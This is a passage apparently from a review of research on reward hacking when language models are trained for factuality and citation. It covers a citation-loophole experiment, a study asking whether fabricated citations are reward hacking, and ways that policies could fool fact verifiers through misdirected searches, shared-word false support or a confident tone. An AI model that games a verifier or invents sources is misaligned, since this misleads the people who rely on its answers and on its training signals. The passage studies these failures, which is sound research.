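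Liu, Cui and colleagues then trained one policy with the original reward and another with the extra penalty, keeping everything else the same. Although the loophole existed, the policy trained with the original reward did not cite an unretrieved passage in any of the 3,840 test answers the researchers checked. The policy trained with the penalty did so in seven.

The behaviour was probably too rare for training to amplify, as the exposure estimate would predict. It appeared in only 18 of 58,368 answers during training with the extra penalty. The original reward also included a small penalty for it, and most replacements lowered the score. There was only one run per reward, so a policy could still discover the behaviour in a longer or different run.

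The policy trained with the penalty cited relevant passages slightly more often, with citation precision up by 2.0 points. But the penalty affected only seven groups of answers, and GRPO's averaging cancelled it in two of them, so the improvement may be due to chance. The penalty also checks only whether the agent retrieved the cited passage, so a policy could still cite one that is on topic but does not support its answer.

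### Whether fake citations are reward hacking

Models without a search tool often invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), Naboulsi tested whether training for approval could be the cause. Naboulsi registered predictions in advance and put 900 questions on US case law, scientific papers and medicine to twelve open models from three families. Each family included a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and versions from three successive stages of further training. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

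| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised fabrication in the further-trained models and lowered it in the original base models, a difference of 47.8 points between the two changes. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was 41.5 points. The only base model among the three, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the drop in the original base models may not hold for base models in general. Base models also gave few citations of any kind, which keeps their fabrication rates low.

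Longer answers don't explain the effect. A prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources produced fabrication rates 28.4 points lower than the one that asked for citations. The difference was 12.6 points in a more conservative analysis.

To distinguish reward hacking from ordinary ignorance, Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase fabrication most on questions where a real source existed but was obscure. The prediction failed. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but not significantly faster than on questions with well-known sources. In a second test, with fifteen models, the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction. The first test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size and the second had an 83% chance, so these null results are informative but not conclusive.

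The timing also weakens the case for reward hacking. Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. The models may have learned to follow requests for citations without having real ones to give. The last stage, which was reinforcement learning for two of the families, produced no measurable further rise after preference training.

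A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to separate true from false statements could not identify fabricated citations, but one trained directly on citations could, with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance. This shows that fabricated citations can be detected, but not that the model represents them as false.

A separate program that compared answers using only surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed, picked the further-trained models' answers in 86% of pairs, mostly because they contained more citations. A reward that counted citations without checking them could therefore encourage fabrication. But the study did not vary any reward during training, so it cannot show that this happened in these models.

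### Which verifier errors the studies tested for

The errors that attack studies induce in fact verifiers differ from padding, silence and fake citations. They depend on wording that misdirects the search, shared words that the verifier counts as support, or a confident tone. The table shows whether each study tested its trained policies for these verifier errors.

| Study | Misdirected search | False support from shared words | Rising confidence |
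|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested directly | Not tested |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested directly | Measured refusals, which rose, but not tone |
| Luo and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested for either reward |
| Amatya and colleagues | Indirect evidence from a second source | Small human audit | Measured refusals, but not tone |
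| Liu, Cui and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Naboulsi | No verifier in training | Not reliably measured | Not tested |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models for training and for the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit one model's quirks would probably have lost some of its advantage. But both versions of the verifier searched Google for the extracted claims, and wording that misled the search in training could have done so again in the evaluation. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved the web pages before training began, so their policy's wording could affect which passages BM25 picked from those pages but could not bring in other pages.

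In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two people compared 300 claims with the evidence the verifier had used. They marked a claim as supported only if the evidence covered every part of it, including names and dates, so they should have caught most errors caused by shared words. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims the verifier had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. The verifier was therefore much more likely to reject a supported claim than to accept an unsupported one.

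The 97% figure excludes claims on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the harder ones. The sample also contained only about 25 accepted claims from each model, too few to show whether training had made false acceptances more common. Because the people judged only the evidence they were given, they could not tell whether a better search would have found evidence against the claim.

Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results gives weak evidence that FactGRPO's policy did not learn to misdirect searches. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for all the models that wrote long answers, partly because Wikipedia leaves out many true facts. But FactGRPO's policy went from slightly below the original model to significantly above it. If it had learned wording that made web searches return false support, its share should have fallen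 more than the original model's. Its training was so short that this result is little evidence about a full run.

The same policy declined to answer 41.4% of the short factual questions, compared with 81.2% for the original model. The initial fine-tuning had already lowered the rate to 41.6%, so reinforcement learning had almost no effect on it. Naboulsi's study recorded no real sources that failed to support the claim, but its checking procedure concentrated on citations whose existence was in doubt, so this result is not evidence that the models cited real sources accurately.
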